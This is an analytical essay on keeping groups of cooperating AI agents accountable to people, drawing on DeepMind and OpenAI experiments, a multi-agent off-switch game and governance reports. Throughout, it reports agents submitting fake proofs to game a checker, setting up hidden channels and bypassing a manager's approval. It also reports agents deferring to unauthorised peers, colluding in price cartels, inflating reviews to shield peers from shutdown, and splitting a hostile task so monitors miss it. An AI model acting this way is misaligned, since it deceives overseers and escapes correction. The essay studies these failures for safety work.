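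The ban on cheating is unlikely to be the main reason, because OpenAI's agents also knew that they had to use the specified method and that other methods would count as a failure. In both cases, agents judged the threat by what they saw or believed. OpenAI's agents feared a check that did not exist and tried to fool it, while some of DeepMind's agents stopped fearing the check after they saw cheats go unpunished.

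Paglieri and colleagues emphasise openness. The channels that spread the exploit also let honest agents see it and organise, whereas there was little dissent in the cases with hidden channels. But openness between agents can't be the whole explanation, because the agents using OpenAI's board could also read what the others were doing, even though the board was hidden from OpenAI.

Who could see the channel may matter more. All of DeepMind's agents had the library from the start, including those making progress honestly. OpenAI's board attracted agents that were already stuck and looking for a way around the test. If DeepMind had counted only the agents that looked for flaws in the checking program, it might have found far fewer objectors.

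The agents' interests also differed. In DeepMind's race, agents that cheated took credit from honest ones, so an agent had reason to object whether it wanted to protect its own chances, help its honest peers or keep the mathematics genuine. Objectors complained that cheats had "swindled" them and asked the organisers to take the credit back. On OpenAI's board, a new way to cheat helped the other agents and harmed an outside company. Helping peers therefore conflicted with respecting the rules, and most agents helped their peers.

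The researchers could test this by leaving each problem open after the first accepted proof, so that one agent's cheating wouldn't stop the others from earning credit. If the agents stopped objecting, they had mainly been defending their share of the credit. If they kept objecting, that would be better evidence that they cared about honest proofs. Even then, some might object because they suspected a test. One of the objectors, prover-phi, guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to see whether agents would cheat.

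## How can cooperation between agents stay answerable to people?

In Google DeepMind's experiment, 86 of the 100 agents never used the exploit, but the group still claimed 34 problems with fake proofs. A group can lack a safety property that most or even all of its members have. Anderson calls such properties non-compositional.

He gives an example from November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude for espionage. They had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces for other Claude agents to carry out. An agent that would have refused the whole job had no reason to refuse its piece, and a monitor that checks one agent at a time can also miss the pattern across them.

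### When agents accept correction alone but not together

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop or correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a reason an agent might allow this. If the agent is unsure what a person wants, it gains by asking first, because the person will stop it if the action would do harm.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that this reasoning can fail with two agents. In its example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, and a different agent controls each one. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or ask the marketing manager to decide. The manager knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes chooses badly. She approves a lone campaign 73% of the time if it would earn 1 unit of profit, and 27% of the time if it would lose 1 unit.

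Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both run, the firm splits its budget, and its profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with Agent 1's estimate first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
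| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, each agent expects slightly more profit from asking the manager (0.49) than from launching (0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But if Agent 2 asks, Agent 1 expects slightly more from launching (0.41) than from asking (0.39), because asking would let the manager run only Agent 2's campaign, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 can predict that Agent 1 will launch. It then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. Both agents bypass the manager, although each would expect a higher profit if both asked.

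The general rule compares the effect an agent expects its action to have with its uncertainty about that effect:

*the agent asks if the size of the expected effect ≤ variance of the effect ÷ (2 × β)*

Here β measures how unreliable the manager is, and it equals 1 in the example. For an agent on its own, the expected effect is 0.48, just below the limit of 0.5. Once Agent 2 has launched, Agent 1 considers only how much adding its own campaign would change the firm's profit. It expects a gain of 0.384, which is above the new limit of 0.16. Under the same rule, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to earn between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other campaign to lose the same amount, so the failure doesn't depend on the exact figure 0.48.

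It does depend on other assumptions. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise them. They want the same thing as the manager and disagree only about the facts. The manager's mistakes are essential, because asking would never have a downside if the agents believed she always picked the most profitable option.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigible agents stay corrigible together, in groups of any size, if the profits from their actions simply add up. They call this exception "knife-edge" because a small extra gain from running both campaigns can break it. With an extra gain of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign stops asking once the other has launched. But an agent that expects 0.3 still asks, so a small departure from addition affects only agents that were already close to the limit. Giving agents nearly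 independent jobs should therefore help. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an analysis of a related game in which an agent learns what a person wants, similarly suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. It also warns against assuming that formal results of this kind carry over to real systems.

### Readable messages and recorded channels

People need to follow agents' conversations to supervise them, but training a team to finish tasks with few tokens pushes its messages towards shorthand. Developers could counter this by rewarding readability. For example, an outside reader, a person or a model that had not trained with the team, could see only the messages and answer questions about what the agents had decided. The team would earn extra reward for each correct answer.

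The evidence for this idea is indirect. Methods for reducing language drift kept agents' wording closer to human language, but the experiments did not test whether a supervisor could catch misconduct. Readable messages are also longer, so they cost more. The main objection is that a message can be clear and still misleading, like Fable 5's public refusal to join a cartel. The reader would therefore have to ask about things that other records can confirm, such as which files an agent changed.

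People also need to know where agents communicate. The Indian Express quotes the DeepMind researchers as arguing that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. The researchers want developers to offer channels that agents find attractive and that people can audit.

The behavior of OpenAI's and DeepMind's agents fits this view. But DeepMind gave channels to all its agents, so its experiment can't show that an official channel prevents hidden ones. A better test would give the same difficult tasks to groups with and without an official message board and count the unofficial boards in each.

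Clark worries that communication makes it easier for agents to develop misaligned goals of their own. Bad ideas can spread as fast through a recorded channel as through a hidden one, and Anthropic's sellers used a public list of offers to keep their prices high. Records give people evidence, but somebody has to read them. At 30 seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July would take one person more than 14 working weeks to read. Other AI models would therefore have to do most of the reading, and they make mistakes too.

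Developers can both offer agents a recorded channel and block other channels. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, includes a list of approved channels among its safeguards. It also describes tagging each piece of data with its origin, so investigators can trace a harmful instruction to its source.

### Treating a peer's request as information

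On OpenAI's message board, many agents followed a coordinator without checking whether it had any authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats this as a general weakness, since agents tend to assume that somebody has authorised the requests they receive. A peer's message to "delete the old database" is good evidence that the peer wants it deleted, but not that the principal does.

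Developers could train agents on a mixture of authorised assignments and equally confident-sounding requests from peers with no authority, and reward them for carrying out only the authorised ones. The agents would need a way to tell the two apart, such as a signed record that traces each assignment back to the principal. When an agent starts another agent, it should generally pass on only some of its permissions, so that no agent gains authority through a chain of delegation.

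Some evidence suggests that agents can learn to resist bad influence. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to mitigate for now. He adds that this may be partly because the ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate. Agents on the open internet are already targets. An assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, recorded 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents reading it, though that figure doesn't measure how many succeeded.

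Checking every request slows a team down, and an agent that doubts its peers may also ignore a true report. Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. A verified record of past behavior would let an agent trust some peers more than others.

A more serious problem is that a subagent which has learned to discount messages from other agents might also discount a person's order to stop relayed by its orchestrator. Developers would have to test for this, for instance by checking that the subagent obeys a signed stop order and ignores an identical unsigned one.

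### What each kind of training risks

Anderson argues that developers will face difficult trade-offs as they train agents in larger groups, because each kind of training can cause a failure of its own:

| What the training encourages | What developers gain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to other agents | Agents accept assignments and divide work easily | Agents drop their own task for whatever the group wants, which makes collusion easier |
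| Competition | Agents can look after their principals' interests in a market | Agents exploit others and seek power over them |
| Resistance to manipulation | Other agents cannot easily exploit them | Agents hold on to their current goal and become harder to correct |

He suggests that rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a team could also encourage agents to claim credit falsely or to hide their work so that others can't take credit for it.

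The evidence for these risks is uneven. Neither OpenAI's explanation of its agents' deference nor Anthropic's explanation of the vending-machine cartels isolates the effect of training. The idea that resistance to manipulation makes agents less corrigible is a prediction.

An agent could defer less to its peers without deferring less to people. For example, it could follow its principal readily but be reluctant to defer to anyone else. To train for this, developers would have to measure deference to the principal and to others separately, because a single score for obedience or independence would hide the difference. These two kinds of deference are hardest to separate when an agent can't verify who is speaking.

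### Rewarding reports

An agent that notices misconduct needs a way to report it to someone who can act on it. Neither OpenAI's agents nor DeepMind's had one. Developers could also reward the agent when a person confirms its report.

DeepMind's objectors needed no such reward, but they had credit to lose. Agents with nothing at stake may keep quiet or even protect the offender. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The results suggest that an agent supervising another may inflate its assessment if it thinks a bad review could get the other agent shut down.

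False alarms could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. If 1% of 10,000 messages involve misconduct, and agents report 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, they will file 90 correct reports and 495 false ones. Penalizing false reports would reduce these, but it would also discourage agents from reporting well-founded suspicions they couldn't prove. Rewarding agents for each confirmed report would give them an incentive to lead a peer into misconduct and then report it.

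How developers use the reports also matters, because training that penalises only the misconduct a grader notices can teach agents to conceal misconduct instead of avoiding it.

### Ostrom's rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities govern shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind researchers see the agents' proof library as a shared resource too, one that needs rules, graduated sanctions and a way for participants to help make the rules. They think repairing the checking program after each exploit is a losing strategy, because cheats are faster and more persistent.

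Under graduated sanctions, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. An agent that submitted a fake proof might first lose credit for it, then lose access to the library for an hour, and later have to leave the group. Small penalties can deter better than large threats if agents expect to receive them:

*expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of the penalty*

If a fake proof earns 1 point, an agent with a 60% chance of being fined 2 points loses 1.2 points on average, which is more than it gains by cheating. But even a fine of 100 points has no effect on an agent that thinks the warning is a bluff, as the DeepMind agents did.

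That supports enforcing the rules, but the agents could not impose penalties, so the experiment did not test Ostrom's approach. Her approach is also harder to apply to agents than to people. Members of a fishing village expect to meet again, whereas *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal don't apply to them. If a new copy with no memory of the penalty can replace an expelled agent, expulsion changes little. Penalties could instead fall on the developer or the principal, who would then have a reason to prevent the next offence.

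Anderson also warns that removing misbehaving groups leaves behind those that are better hidden and more persistent, so sanctions would have to come with better detection.

If agents write the rules, they could also leave out the people they work for. Anthropic's agents, for example, settled their dispute over a programming language with a contest, without asking their users. Those users would need to help make the rules and be able to overturn what the agents agree.

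### Testing groups and mixing models

Developers can't rely on tests of single agents if safety properties don't carry over to groups. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Yet in August 2026, he found hardly any group tests in system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks. He names only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

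Carichon and colleagues call for simulations and benchmarks that measure how alignment changes as agents interact. A single test before release would miss changes that develop later, such as the agents' habit of approving work they hadn't seen, which never appeared in the first episode. When agents belong to different organisations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes joint exercises in a shared test environment, including attempts to spread harmful instructions from a compromised agent to the others.

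The number of such tests grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models need ten individual tests, but they can form 715 different groups of four, counting groups with several copies of one model. Small groups also rarely reveal rare behavior. If one agent in 10,000 would open an unsanctioned channel, a test with 100 agents has only about a 1% chance of showing it. Group tests can find common failures, but a clean result from a small group is weak evidence about how a very large one would behave.

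Agents built on different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model, but their conventions should also be less compatible. A developer can preserve the workers' shared conventions by keeping the workers identical and using a different model only to check them. Anderson recommends this for monitors and would prefer a model from a different family, because whatever misleads the workers could also mislead a closely related model. The protection is limited because models from different companies may have learned similar mistakes from similar data. An organisation also may not know which models its partners use, so two agents that seem independent could be running on the same model.

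### Who answers for the group?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that somebody identifiable should answer for each agent, including its actions and the limits placed on it. It also says that some failures come from interactions between agents and can't be traced to a single one. So even if somebody answers for every agent, there may be no one who answers for what the agents do together.

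Keeping agents' cooperation answerable to people is easiest when one organisation runs all the agents, because it can change their instructions, inspect their records and shut the whole system down. Even then, the records may be spread across many agents, so investigators may have to piece together what happened.

Responsibility is divided when several organisations use agents under shared rules. Suppose a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee, meaning bags, and the supplier's agent reads this as 18 crates. Each agent acted correctly on its own reading, so each firm can blame the other, and neither can reverse the order alone once it is binding. The report suggests that the firms agree beforehand what such terms mean and whose reading prevails in a dispute. They would also need shared records, because each firm normally keeps its own and can't inspect the other's agent.

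Such an agreement protects the parties to it, but the group can still harm outsiders. In a cartel of sellers' agents, for example, no agent works for the customers. The marketplace operator could set rules and look for suspicious patterns across all the sellers. But if it earns a commission on each sale, it may have little reason to object to high prices, and customers would have to rely on a public regulator.

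On the open internet, agents can meet without any shared authority. The report advises organisations to distrust unknown agents by default and to verify and contain every interaction. Organisations can enter this setting without noticing, for example when a company builds a service agent for human customers and some customers send their own agents. The report identifies risks that no existing body can manage, but it makes no policy recommendations and leaves open who should manage them.

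Correction also becomes harder with several principals. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. With *p* as the chance that the other system waits, the expected payoffs are:

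*wait: 6p + 2(1 − p)*

*act: 4p + 3(1 − p)*

Waiting is better if *p* is above one-third. These payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why neither nation can solve the problem alone. A government can train its own system to wait for approval, but that system also needs some reason to expect the other nation's system to wait.
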